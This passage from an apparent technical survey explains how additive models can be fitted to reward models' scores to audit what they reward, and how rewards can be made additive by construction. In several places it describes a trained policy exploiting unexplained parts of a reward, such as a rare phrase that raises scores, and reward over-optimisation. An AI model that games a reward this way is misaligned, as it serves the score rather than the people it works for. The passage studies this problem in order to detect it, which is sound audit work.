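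Zhang and colleagues instead simplified the networks. Their curve for each feature is a weighted sum of 100 cosine waves with fixed frequencies and offsets, which approximates a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model of smooth functions. Training adjusts only the 100 weights. Fitting them to a reward model's scores is a least-squares problem with a penalty on large weights. It has a single solution, so repeated runs with the same waves give the same curves. The method uses about one-sixtieth as many parameters as Agarwal and colleagues' networks, with similar accuracy.

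*Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles* (Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues, 2023) keeps the networks but adds a prior, an initial assumption that each network's weights are close to zero. The data determine how strongly this assumption applies to each feature. On artificial data with known curves, an ordinary neural additive model produced jagged curves, even for a feature with no effect. The Bayesian version recovered the smooth curves and produced a flat one for that feature. It also predicted better than the ordinary model on 13 of 14 standard datasets and tied on the other.

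A flat curve from this method is still ambiguous, because the feature may be irrelevant or another feature may carry the same information. In intensive-care data, the curve for patients' bicarbonate levels was flat because the model also included the anion gap, which is calculated partly from bicarbonate. When Bouchiat and colleagues removed the anion gap and retrained the model, the risk appeared on the bicarbonate curve. In an audit, the curve for word count could similarly be flat only because the number of sentences is also a feature.

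### Error bands

An error band should show how much a curve would change if the auditor collected new responses and fitted the model again. The spread of an ensemble is at best a rough estimate of this. Bouchiat and colleagues found that ensembles of networks with common activation functions tend to converge on nearly the same curve, which makes the spread too small. They also found that exponential units only partly fix the problem. Ortega-Fernandez and Sestelo instead leave dropout on after training, evaluate each network many times and use the variation between the results.

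The usual way to estimate uncertainty in boosting machines is the bootstrap, which refits the model to many random resamples of the data. Fang, Tan and colleagues tested it on artificial additive data with 1,000 observations in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026). Its 95% intervals contained the true value only 29% of the time with five features and 51% with 20. Their alternative averages the trees instead of summing them, which makes the statistical behaviour of the curves easier to derive. The version they tested also leaves a feature's own trees out of the residuals, as backfitting does. Its intervals reached about 95% coverage and took 12 seconds with 20 features, against 43 for the bootstrap. But they were almost five times as wide, and the model's predictions were less accurate, with an error of 1.00 against 0.58.

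Bouchiat and colleagues use a Laplace approximation, which models uncertainty about the weights as a normal distribution around their fitted values. *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026) applies a version of this approximation to the last layer of each network in an ensemble, then adds the variation between ensemble members.

Bouchiat and colleagues compute the uncertainty band for each curve as if the other curves were fixed. In an audit, the band around the length curve therefore omits the possibility that some of the length effect belongs to lists. If two features have straight-line effects and a correlation of 0.6, the band is about 20% too narrow. At a correlation of 0.95, the correct band is 3.2 times as wide as the computed one. None of these methods produces bands that cover the distortion from leaving a relevant feature out of the model.

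### Pairwise terms

A model can include a limited amount of interaction by adding terms that depend on two features:

score ≈ c + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ).

Each pairwise term is a surface, which an auditor can plot as a heat map. If lists raise a reward model's score for long answers but lower it for short ones, a surface for length and lists can show this.

In Chang and colleagues' tests on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., every purely additive model had an error of about 100 rentals per hour. Adding pairwise terms halved the error to about 50, mainly by capturing that demand peaks at commuting times on working days and around midday on other days. An unrestricted model had an error of 36. Three of the purely additive models also showed rentals rising as the weather got colder, which is implausible, and adding pairwise terms removed this rise from the single-feature curves. The purely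 additive models agreed on this point, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

Pairwise terms make it ambiguous again which term should get credit for an effect, because a model can store an effect of length either in the length curve or in the surface for length and list count. Chang and colleagues resolve this with a step called "purification". If the surface averages 0.3 over all list counts at 800 words, they subtract 0.3 from the surface at that length and add 0.3 to the length curve there. They repeat this for both features until the surface averages roughly zero at every length and every list count.

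Twenty features form 190 pairs, and training a separate network for each would take a lot of computation. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by adding a layer that selects features during training. Bouchiat and colleagues first fit a curve for each feature, then add the ten pairs whose networks appear most closely linked. *Neural Additive Experts* (2026) relaxes additivity further by giving each feature several networks and letting the other features influence how much weight each network gets. The effect of length can then vary with the other features, so a single curve can no longer describe it.

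### Text features

All these models were designed mainly for tables of numbers, so an auditor first has to turn each response into measurements. A network could instead read text directly. Agarwal and colleagues mention a genomics model in which each network reads a DNA sequence, and *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text* (2025) applies additive structure to language models. Such a model could show how much one part of a text contributes to the total, but an auditor couldn't plot a paragraph's contribution as a curve. A network that reads the paragraph could also respond to its length, tone and correctness all at once, so the auditor would still need to measure these to separate their effects.

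### Choosing a method for 100,000 responses

With 20 features and 100,000 scored responses, most of these methods are practical to run. Zhang and colleagues' method solves for only 2,001 numbers, regardless of the number of responses. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) reports that boosting machines took about four minutes on a census dataset of 33,000 rows and eight minutes on 285,000 card transactions. Tuning reduced these times to 26 seconds and about five minutes, with no loss of accuracy.

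Ensembles of neural additive models take much longer to train. Zhang and colleagues measured 5.5 seconds per pass through 10,000 rows with five features on a graphics processor. At that rate, training 20 models for 100 passes over 100,000 responses would take about 30 hours, although larger batches and parallel training could shorten this considerably. The estimates in the table are based on these figures.

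| Method | Smoothness | Jumps | Error bands | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splines | Smooth, with an adjustable penalty | Blurred | Well-established theory | Seconds to minutes |
| Gaussian-process version | Smooth, with an adjustable width | Blurred | None in the published method | Seconds to minutes |
| Explainable boosting machine | Stepped | Captured | Bootstrap too narrow in tests; newer intervals much wider | Minutes, or hours with a bootstrap |
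| Neural additive ensemble | Often jagged | Captured with exponential units | Spread between models, often too narrow | Hours to a day or more |
| Bayesian neural additive model | Smooth | Probably softened | One band per curve, ignoring trade-offs between curves | One training run |
| NODE-GAM | Small steps | Captured | None built in | One training run |

A neural additive model has no clear advantage over the older methods for this kind of audit. An auditor could sensibly start by fitting splines and a boosting machine to the same responses. If the boosting machine's curve drops suddenly at 800 words where the spline slopes gently, the auditor can compare the average partial residuals just below and just above 800 words, using responses held out from both fits.

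## How is an additive model fitted to an existing reward model?

An auditor collects responses, scores them with the reward model and fits an additive model to the scores. The additive model is a surrogate, a simple model that approximates a complicated one in order to explain it. This process is called distillation, with the reward model as the teacher and the additive model as the student. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, used additive students to explain networks that make predictions from tables of numbers. Their method needs only the teacher's outputs, so it would also work for a reward model whose weights the auditor cannot see. The main complication is that a reward model's scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt.

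### Prompts, features and scores

The auditor starts by choosing prompts and several responses to each. The curves will depend on this choice, so the responses should resemble those the policy is likely to write. A prompt with only one response contributes nothing, because its score can't be compared with another. A prompt with m responses gives m − 1 independent score differences. With 100,000 scores, two responses to each of 50,000 prompts give 50,000 differences, while ten responses to each of 10,000 prompts give 90,000 but cover fewer topics. The responses to a prompt must also differ in the features under study. If every answer is about 300 words long, the auditor can learn almost nothing about how length affects the score.

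Before fitting anything, the auditor sets aside perhaps a fifth of the prompts, with all their responses, for testing.

The next step is to measure the features. A script can count words and list items, and a language model can rate flattery or check correctness. Simple text matching can also work quite well. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used it to measure features such as hedging, deflection and questions, then fitted a linear model to the rewards in three training environments. Adding these features to a rating of harmfulness raised the share of reward variation explained by about 19 percentage points in two environments, but by very little in the third.

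The auditor then collects the raw scores, not the probabilities derived from them. Score gaps of 6 and 8 points both correspond to a predicted preference above 99.7%, but a policy trained on raw scores gains 2 more points from the second. One score per response is enough. When *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) rescored responses with three reward models on different hardware and at higher numerical precision, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.9996 or above. *Poolwise* also cut off inputs at 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words). With such a limit, a length curve may flatten only because the reward model never receives the rest of the text.

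### Fitting score differences

Comparisons leave prompt-level shifts undetermined, and these shifts can be very large. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski examined six reward models on HelpSteer2, a public set of rated responses. Differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores, but essentially none of the variation in human ratings of the same responses. An additive model fitted to the raw scores would fit these shifts using whatever features happened to differ between prompts, as in the earlier example of programming answers and small talk.

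The remedy is to give each prompt x its own constant a(x):

r(x, A) ≈ a(x) + Σ fⱼ(Aⱼ),

where Aⱼ is the value of feature j in response A. Subtracting the same equation for response B gives

r(x, A) − r(x, B) ≈ Σ [fⱼ(Aⱼ) − fⱼ(Bⱼ)].

The constant has cancelled, and a curve for any feature of the prompt alone, such as its topic or length, would cancel too, because that feature has the same value for A and B.

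An auditor can fit the constants or the differences. In backfitting, the prompt becomes one more feature, and its smoother is the average partial residual within each prompt. In a neural additive model, the same networks process both responses, and training minimises the squared error in the predicted difference. The two approaches give the same curves if every prompt has the same number of responses m. Writing eᵢ for the error on response i before the constant, and ē for the average error within the prompt,

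Σ (eᵢ − eₖ)² over all pairs = m Σ (eᵢ − ē)².

An auditor who subtracts each prompt's average score before fitting also has to subtract each prompt's average from the curve's values. Subtracting only from the scores makes the curves too flat. If half the variation in length lies between prompts, a straight line fitted this way has half the correct slope. Subtracting each prompt's average length as well corrects a straight line, but not a curve that bends. Suppose the score rises by one point per 100 words up to 400 words and then stays level. Answers of 100 and 300 words to one prompt differ by 2 points, while answers of 500 and 700 words to another get the same score. After average length is subtracted, both pairs have lengths of −100 and +100, so the fit averages them and finds a difference of 1 point for each.

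*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) fitted a linear model of this kind, with a constant for each prompt, to a language reward model.

Features of the prompt can still change the effect of other features. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Learning-to-Rank with Generalized Additive Models*, faced this problem in search, where the query plays the part of the prompt. Most methods for training a ranking model use only score differences between results for the same query, so a separate curve for the time of day would cancel. They instead let features of the query set the weight of each result's curves:

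score = Σ wⱼ(query) fⱼ(resultⱼ).

Distance can then matter more in a search for hotels than in a search for a convention centre. For a reward model, the same formula could give length more weight for explanation requests than for yes-or-no questions. The length curve would have the same shape for both kinds of prompt but a different height.

Discarding the prompt constants is right for an audit of policy training, but developers also use reward models to filter training data, where they compare scores across many prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the top 30% of responses in one dataset, first by raw score and then after subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score. For all six reward models, the subtraction lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale. The differences between prompts evidently carried some useful information,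 so an audit of a data filter would have to examine them too.

### Choosing a unit

A reward model's scale is arbitrary, since halving every score and doubling the reward's weight in training gives the same result. A 0.8-point rise in the length curve therefore means little until it is compared with the typical gap between two responses to the same prompt, for example the root mean square of their score differences.

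Suppose one reward model's length curve rises by 1.2 points between 300 and 600 words, and its typical gap is 2.4 points. A second model's curve rises by 0.3 points over the same range, and its typical gap is also 0.3 points. The rise is half the typical gap in the first model and equal to it in the second, even though the first curve rises four times as much in raw points.

Some training algorithms make a similar conversion. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, normalises rewards within each group of responses to the same task. As *SeekJudge* (2026) points out, only the relative scores within the group affect the policy.

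The auditor should still report the typical gap in raw points. If the responses to each prompt are nearly identical, the gap will be tiny and every curve will look tall.

### Fidelity

Fidelity is the share of variation in the reward model's scores that the surrogate reproduces on new data. For a reward model, the useful version covers pairs of responses to the held-out prompts:

fidelity = 1 − Σ (actual gap − predicted gap)² / Σ (actual gap)².

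Including the prompt constants would inflate this figure. If half the variation lies between prompts and the curves reproduce 30% of the rest, a surrogate with a constant for each prompt reproduces 65% of the total, but 50 of those 65 percentage points come from the constants rather than the features.

If the surrogate reproduces 60% of the within-prompt variation and the gaps are roughly normally distributed, it agrees with the reward model about which of two responses scores higher in 78% of pairs. The remaining 40% of the variation comes from unlisted features, interactions, and errors in measuring or fitting the listed features, and it may include whatever a policy will exploit.

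High fidelity would not rule this out either, because fidelity weights each feature by how much it varies in the audit data, and a policy can make a rare feature common. A phrase that appears in one response in a thousand and raises the score by three typical gaps accounts for less than 2% of the variation, so a surrogate with 98% fidelity could miss it entirely. A policy that learned to use the phrase every time would gain three typical gaps on almost every response.

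An auditor can divide the unexplained part by fitting an unrestricted model, such as XGBoost, to the same features and score differences. If that model reaches 75%, interactions among the listed features account for at least some of the extra 15 points, and the last 25 probably come mostly from features that are missing or badly measured. The auditor can then read the pairs with the largest errors and look for new features to add. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automates a similar search. It generates explanations from differences between high- and low-scoring responses, then tests each one by adding the proposed property to a response or removing it. The paper objects to fixed lists of attributes because they can't reveal a scoring rule that nobody thought to include, and an additive surrogate has the same limitation.

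### Curves, error bands and rankings

The auditor centres each curve on zero before plotting it, so only differences along a curve are meaningful. If the length curve is at −0.2 for 300 words and +0.3 for 600, the surrogate scores a 600-word answer half a typical gap higher than a 300-word answer whose other listed features are the same.

The auditor can compute error bands with the bootstrap by refitting the model to each resample and taking the middle 95% of the curves at each length. Each resample has to draw whole prompts with all their responses, because responses to the same prompt are not independent.

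The last step is to rank the features by the spread of their contributions. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) describes two common measures, the average absolute value of a feature's centred curve over the data and the curve's variance. In a reward audit, either measure should use differences between responses to the same prompt. Otherwise, a feature such as the response's language would rank too high, because it may vary a lot across the dataset but hardly ever between two responses to the same prompt.

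Both measures favour common features. The rare phrase from the example above changes the reward by three typical gaps, but the average absolute value of its centred curve is only 0.006. A second ranking, by the difference between each curve's highest and lowest points, would put the phrase near the top, provided it was on the list. That ranking is more sensitive to noise where data are sparse, so it needs the error bands beside it.

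### Tests of distilled curves

In a test by Tan, Caruana and colleagues, additive students' curves reflected what their teachers had learned, including the teachers' mistakes, rather than patterns in the data that the teachers had missed. The data came from a known additive function of eight features, plus two features that had no effect. The teachers were a large network and a very small one, trained on 50,000 samples. The large network's error was 0.14 and the small one's was 0.48, on a function that ranged from about −7 to 9. The large network's students recovered curves close to the true ones, except at some sharp bends, while the small network's students found only the rough shapes.

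In a further test on data from pneumonia patients, the teacher received blood oxygen and breathing rate only as broad categories, while the student received the exact measurements. The student's curves still had steps at the category boundaries.

Tan, Caruana and colleagues also compared distillation with other ways of producing one curve per feature. One, partial dependence, sets a feature to the same value in every row of the data and averages the model's predictions. Another averages Shapley values, which divide each prediction among its features. On a dataset of loans, the distilled curves reproduced the teacher's scores with an error of about 1.7, against 3.9 for partial dependence and 4.8 for averaged Shapley values. On bicycle rentals the advantage was small, with errors of 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96 respectively. Partial dependence would also be hard to apply to text, because nobody can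 set a response's length to 300 words without changing anything else.

Tan, Caruana and colleagues used the curves to find at least one surprising error. In a credit-scoring dataset, experts expected 16 features to push the prediction consistently up or consistently down. Fifteen curves had the expected direction, but the curve for months since the most recent account opened had the opposite one. The researchers then varied this feature directly and queried the network, and the prediction moved in the same unexpected direction for 70% of the samples.

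Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, tested whether people can use such curves. In the main comparison, 24 people with some training in machine learning saw either additive curves or a decision tree fitted to the same network. Of those who saw the curves, 45% ranked all five features correctly, while nobody who saw the tree did. But only a third of the curve group could work out how a given rise in temperature would change the prediction. The groups were small, but an auditor would be wise to print the important differences as numbers next to each plot.

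### Distill-and-Compare

A curve shows what a model rewards, but not whether the model should reward it. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) addressed this by fitting two additive models to the same data. The mimic model predicts the black box's scores, and the outcome model predicts what actually happened. Both use the same features and the same version of the explainable boosting machine, so an auditor can subtract one curve from the other.

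The scores and outcomes first need a common scale. Two of the four scores in the study were not linearly related to the log-odds of the outcome, so Tan and colleagues transformed them with an increasing curve to make the relationship linear. They then repeatedly split the data, refitted both models and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the curves at each value.

The table shows how closely the mimic models reproduced the scores on new data. Random forests allow interactions, so comparing an additive model with them shows how much accuracy the additive model loses by leaving interactions out.

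| Score | Predicts | Scale | Additive model's error | Random forest's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-Frisk | Weapon possession | 0–5 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Chicago Police | Involvement in a shooting | 0–500 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| COMPAS | Reoffending | 1–10 | 2.01 | 2.02 |
| Lending Club | Loan default | 2–36 | 2.60 | 2.48 |

The first two scores served as tests because part of the answer was known. The Stop-and-Frisk score was a simple formula that gave 3 points for one feature and 1 point each for two others. Using 126,457 police stops with 40 features, the mimic model recovered these numbers and gave zero points to the other features. The Chicago Police had published 16 features and stated that their score used only eight. For the other eight, which included race and sex, the mimic model's curves were flat but the outcome model's were not, so those features carried information about the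 outcome that the score did not use.

COMPAS is a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The mimic and outcome curves agreed for the number of previous offences and for ages 20 to 70. They disagreed for 18- and 19-year-olds, whom COMPAS rated as low risk although their risk appeared to be the highest in the outcomes. COMPAS also assigned more risk to African Americans, and less to Caucasians, than the outcomes supported. The two models had opposite gender effects, and COMPAS assigned too much risk to women.

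The Lending Club comparison used a pairwise term. In the outcomes, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than in later years. This pattern was much weaker in the score, perhaps because the company updated its model slowly.

Tan and colleagues note that such a gap can arise because the data contain few people of a certain kind (only 3% of the COMPAS sample was aged 18 to 20), because the black box has a simpler form than the outcome model, or because it uses features that the auditor lacks. To test for missing features, they checked whether the two models tended to make large errors on the same people, as they should if a missing feature influences both the score and the outcome. The correlation between the errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores. Adding 3,000 more people barely improved the COMPAS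 mimic model, which also suggests that it lacked features rather than data. This makes the COMPAS findings the least secure of the four, although they are the most striking.

### Comparing a reward model with human choices

The same design carries over to reward models, with human choices in place of outcomes. The auditor needs pairs of responses with a recorded human choice, preferably pairs that the reward model did not see in training. The outcome model is

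log-odds that a person prefers A to B = Σ [gⱼ(Aⱼ) − gⱼ(Bⱼ)],

and the auditor compares each g with the matching curve f from the reward model's scores.

The scales have to match here too. The Bradley-Terry formula treats a score difference as log-odds, but a reward model can be overconfident. The auditor can find the multiplier t for which σ(t × score difference) best predicts the human choices, then multiply all scores by t. A more flexible transformation, like the one in *Distill-and-Compare*, would be a mistake because its effect would depend on the level of each score, which is arbitrary from prompt to prompt.

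Unlisted features also flatten the human curves but not the reward model's. Suppose the reward model reproduces human preferences perfectly, and an unlisted feature unrelated to length contributes differences with a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale. Least squares recovers the correct length slope from the reward model's scores, but a logistic model fitted to the human choices gives a slope about a third too low, because the unlisted feature makes the choices look more random. The auditor would then see a gap between the two slopes even though the reward model matches human preferences. The auditor can avoid this by converting the reward model's scaled score differences into probabilities and fitting the same logistic model to those, which flattens both sets of curves equally.

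Suppose after these corrections the reward model's length curve rises by 0.4 between 300 and 600 words, while the human curve rises by 0.1. For pairs like these, with the other listed features held equal, the reward model favours the longer answer more strongly than the annotators did. This is a good reason to investigate, but the reward model may be overvaluing something unlisted that accompanies length, such as a confident tone, rather than length itself. A gap may also be deliberate, for example if developers curated the training data against verbosity.

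The comparison can detect where a reward model differs from its annotators, but it misses cases where both differ from what the developers want. For example, if hurried annotators prefer long answers because they look thorough, a reward model that copies this preference will match the human curve exactly. Tan and colleagues make the same point about COMPAS, where historical discrimination may have biased the outcomes themselves.

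Human choices also provide much less information than scores. The standard error of even a straight-line length effect, in log-odds per standard deviation of the length difference, is at least 0.06 with 1,000 comparisons and at least 0.02 with 10,000. Correlated features increase these errors, and a curve with bends needs even more data. For most features, the width of the band around the human curve will limit how small a gap the auditor can detect.

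## Can a reward be additive by construction?

A surrogate nearly always leaves part of the reward model's score unexplained, and a policy may exploit that part. Developers could avoid this gap by making the reward itself additive, so that the curves add up to the reward exactly. The reward could then express only preferences that a sum of curves can represent, and they would have to define the features or let a network learn them.

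### Additive value functions

Decision analysts have worked with this restriction for decades. They describe a person's preferences with a value function, which gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. An additive value function U has the form of an additive model, with one curve u for each criterion.

Few people could draw such curves, but most can rank a handful of options. The UTA method, which Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos introduced in 1982, infers the curves from the rankings. *UTA-poly and UTA-splines* (Sobrie, Gillis and colleagues, 2016) describes how the analyst divides the range of each criterion into segments, with each curve a straight line within a segment. If the person prefers a to b, then U(a) must exceed U(b), so every ranked pair adds one constraint. Linear programming then finds the increasing curves that satisfy the constraints with the smallest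 total error.

The number of segments matters, as an example from Sobrie and colleagues shows. A person ranks four options on two criteria:

| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Rank | Value with straight lines | Value with cubic curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | 0 | 1 (tied) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| b | 0 | 100 | 1 (tied) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| c | 25 | 75 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| d | 75 | 25 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

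With one straight line per criterion, the tie between a and b forces both lines to have the same slope. Because each option's two values add up to 100, equal slopes give all four options the same total. Curves can reproduce the ranking.

Rankings rarely determine a single set of curves. If someone prefers a 300-word answer with a list to a 600-word answer without one, the list must be worth more than the extra 300 words, but we can't tell from the ranking how much more. Some versions of UTA choose curves from the middle of those that fit the ranking, while others report only conclusions that hold for all of them. The Bradley-Terry model gets more information from comparisons because it treats how often people prefer one response to another as a measure of the difference in value.

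### Preferential independence

An additive value function can represent a set of preferences only if they satisfy a condition called preferential independence. Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information*, explain that under this condition a person can compare two objects without knowing the values of the attributes on which the objects agree. If two cars are the same colour, for example, the colour should not affect which combination of price and range the buyer prefers. Together with some technical conditions, preferential independence also guarantees that an additive value function exists.

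Meals often violate it. Many people prefer red wine to white with steak, but white to red with fish. An additive value function would need

- u(red) + u(steak) > u(white) + u(steak), so u(red) > u(white)
- u(white) + u(fish) > u(red) + u(fish), so u(white) > u(red).

An additive reward cannot represent some preferences, however flexible its curves are. For example, a reader may want a correct answer to include more detail but a wrong one to be short, and no single length curve works for both.

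An additive reward has to meet a stricter condition than an additive ranking: changing one feature must change the score by the same amount at every value of the others. Suppose a response's value is its correctness multiplied by its clarity. More clarity is always better, so the ranking satisfies independence, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with the same ranking. But the logarithm changes the differences between scores, and both the Bradley-Terry model and policy training depend on those differences. If clarity rises from 1 to 2, the product rises by 1 point for a response with correctness 1 and by 4 points for one with correctness 4. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that people choose the clearer response 73% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second. With the logarithm, it predicts 67% in both cases.

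The condition also applies to one person at a time, whereas reward models usually learn from many annotators. Auriau and colleagues give an example in which raising an electric car's range from 100 to 200 kilometres is worth 10 units to a commuter and only 2 to a long-distance traveller. They prove that an analyst can recover both people's curves from a finite number of questions, even without knowing who gave which answer. The proof assumes noiseless answers, which real annotators do not give.

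### Adding a free network

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A hybrid machine learning framework for analyzing human decision making*, relax the independence condition by adding an unrestricted neural network to the sum:

score = α × (sum of curves) + (1 − α) × (network output).

Training adjusts the curves, the network and the mixing weight α together. An α close to 1 suggests that the model's output comes mostly from the sum of curves, and an α close to 0 suggests that it comes mostly from the network. The curves are polynomials and, unlike those in UTA, can both rise and fall.

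In simulations, Guo and colleagues fixed α at 20 values between 0 and 1 and measured how well each model predicted which of two options had the higher score. When the true score was a sum of the attributes, the best values of α lay between 0.8 and 1. When the true score included interactions, accuracy generally fell as α rose. On one dataset with three attributes and pairwise interactions, an ordinary additive model reached an AUC of 0.69, the hybrid 0.77 and an unrestricted network 0.79.

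However, α does not measure how much of the score is additive. A model with α = 0.8 makes the same predictions as one with α = 0.4, curves twice as tall and a network output a third as large. The network can also learn part of a feature's separate effect, which is then missing from the curve. Comparing the hybrid's accuracy with a purely additive model's would be a more reliable test. *Neural Additive Experts* controls additivity more directly, by penalising differences between the several networks that serve one feature. Once those networks are identical, weighting them differently based on the other features doesn't change the output, so the model is exactly additive.

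A reward model can also allow interactions by using a decision tree instead of a separate curve for each feature. Bewley and Lecue (2022) learn such a tree from human comparisons in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*. Each branch ends in a fixed reward for one combination of conditions, so a reader can follow the rules but cannot see the overall effect of any one feature.

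### A reward learned from clinicians

*Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (Chang, Adam and colleagues, 2021) learns an additive reward from what experts did instead of what they said they preferred. The method trains two models against each other. One is a policy trained to imitate the expert, and the other is trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's. The second model contains the reward, a NODE-GAM whose curves come from decision trees. The reward depends on the patient's predicted state after a treatment, on the assumption that doctors choose treatments for their expected results.

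They first tested the method in a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with 1,440 possible patient states. Because they wrote the true reward, they could measure how far the learned curves were from it. They compared their model with a version limited to straight lines, and repeated the test with two discount factors, which set how much the expert cares about later results. At 0.9, a reward five steps ahead counts 59% as much as an immediate one, and at 0.5 only 3% as much.

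| True reward | Discount factor | Distance, curves | Distance, straight lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, with bends | 0.9 | 0.282 | 0.471 |
| Additive, with bends | 0.5 | 0.345 | 0.547 |
| Linear | 0.9 | 0.073 | 0.016 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 0.195 | 0.343 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the version with the same form as the true reward was closer to it. At 0.5, the straight-line version was further from the true reward even when that reward was linear, because its line for glucose sloped the wrong way.

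A reward with the wrong curves can still produce good behaviour. At a discount factor of 0.5, a variant that based the reward on the patient's current state was further from the true curves (0.421), but its policy earned the same true reward (−0.357, against the expert's −0.356), so watching the policies would not have distinguished the two rewards.

Chang and colleagues then applied the method to records of 9,404 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure. The policy chose among four levels each of fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and matched the clinicians' choice 74.7% of the time. The straight-line version did about equally well, but its reward was much less plausible. The additive model's curves bent close to several clinical thresholds:

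- The reward for mean arterial pressure rose above 65 mmHg and fell after 100, which matches the normal range.
- The reward for lactate, a sign that tissues lack oxygen, dropped once the level passed 2 mmol/L.
- The reward for oxygen pressure in the blood fell sharply just above 100 mmHg, where excess oxygen becomes a concern.

The straight lines sloped the opposite way for lactate, blood oxygen and the patient's level of consciousness. Chang and colleagues think a linear model compensates for being unable to fit a bend by reversing the slopes of correlated features. Guo and colleagues saw something similar in a simulation with interactions, where linear regression got the direction of two of the three effects wrong.

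The additive curves also had faults. They gave high rewards to a systolic blood pressure of about 200, to very low blood oxygen and to a heart rate of 20. Chang and colleagues describe the first two as artefacts, which seems right. But they judge the curves by clinical guidelines, which clinicians do not always follow, so a curve that departs from a guideline could reflect either an error in the model or the clinicians' actual practice.

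The 74.7% match is also weak evidence for the reward, because a penalty early in training kept the policy close to a direct imitation of the clinicians. Without the penalty, the match fell to 12.9%. The method also assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

### Language rewards built from named features

The simplest additive reward for text is a weighted sum of a language model's ratings of each response on a list of named qualities. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, used 13 qualities, such as factuality, readability and relevance, plus the response's length. They fitted one coefficient per feature to human comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry formula, so each feature's curve is a straight line.

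In a comparison of this reward with an ordinary reward model, each picked the best of 16 responses, and another language model, Claude 2, judged whether the pick was better than a random response. Both rewards used the same 3-billion-parameter language model. On a dataset of conversations with an assistant, the additive reward's picks won 74% of the time and the ordinary reward model's 59%. On a dataset of forum questions, the difference was too small to matter (58% against 56%). Using GPT-3.5 for the ratings raised the additive reward's win rate to 81% on the conversations and 67% on the forum questions.

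The additive reward also resisted over-optimisation better. Go and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, selecting from up to 256 responses. The gap between the proxy and gold scores grew for every reward, but for the additive ones it was smaller and the gold score started to diverge later. With only 14 coefficients to fit, the reward is limited in how many accidental patterns it can learn from the comparisons.

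The coefficients are easy to read, but the features are harder to interpret. In the GPT-3.5 version, the largest coefficient, 0.246, belongs to "helpfulness". This reveals little about the reward, because the helpfulness rating comes from a large neural network and could depend on length or tone. In the other version, the largest coefficient is positive and belongs to "fail-to-consider-context". The name suggests that the reward favours responses that ignore the context, but the scale probably runs from bad to good, because better responses tend to have higher ratings on this feature in the examples Go and colleagues print.

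A concept-bottleneck reward model learns to predict the ratings instead of needing them supplied each time. One part of the network predicts a score for each named concept, and the response can affect the reward only through those scores. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) used ten concepts, including correctness, verbosity and safety. A second part of the network sets the concepts' weights based on the prompt, much as the query sets the weights in the search rankings of Zhuang and colleagues. For any one prompt, the reward is a weighted sum of the concept scores.

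Labeling every concept is expensive, so Laguna and colleagues mainly studied which labels to collect. The model's concept predictions improved faster when they chose the labels expected to most reduce its uncertainty than when they chose at random, but its accuracy on preferences stayed about the same. They did not compare it with an ordinary reward model. That comparison would have shown little on their data, because they generated the preference labels as a linear combination of the ten concepts, which an additive model would almost certainly fit well.

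Laguna and colleagues also warn about leakage, in which a concept score carries information that its name doesn't describe. Their model learns from preferences and concept labels together, so it can improve its predictions by encoding other useful information in a concept score. If annotators liked a confident tone and no concept covered it, the "correctness" score might rise slightly for confident answers. The reward would still be an exact sum of ten terms, but the name of one term would be misleading.

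### SARM

Some additive rewards use features that nobody named in advance. The model in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) scores a response as a weighted sum of learned features, with separate weights for each person, which suits raters who disagree. Raters only rank responses and don't have to explain what they care about. However, a sum of unnamed features is no easier to interpret than an ordinary reward model.

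*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces SARM, a reward model designed to find features that people can name afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a language model's internal state as a much longer list of numbers, almost all zero, from which it can approximately reconstruct the original state. Because only a few numbers are nonzero at a time, each tends to correspond to a recognisable pattern in the text.

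Zhang and colleagues built SARM in three steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the internal states of a Llama 3 model, taken from its middle layer at the ends of sentences in ordinary web text.
2. They discarded the layers above the middle and attached one weight to each feature, so that the score is Σ zᵢwᵢ, where zᵢ is the activation of feature i and wᵢ its weight. They then trained the weights and the remaining layers on human preferences, keeping the autoencoder fixed.
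3. They collected texts that activated each feature and had GPT-4o write a description of what the texts had in common.

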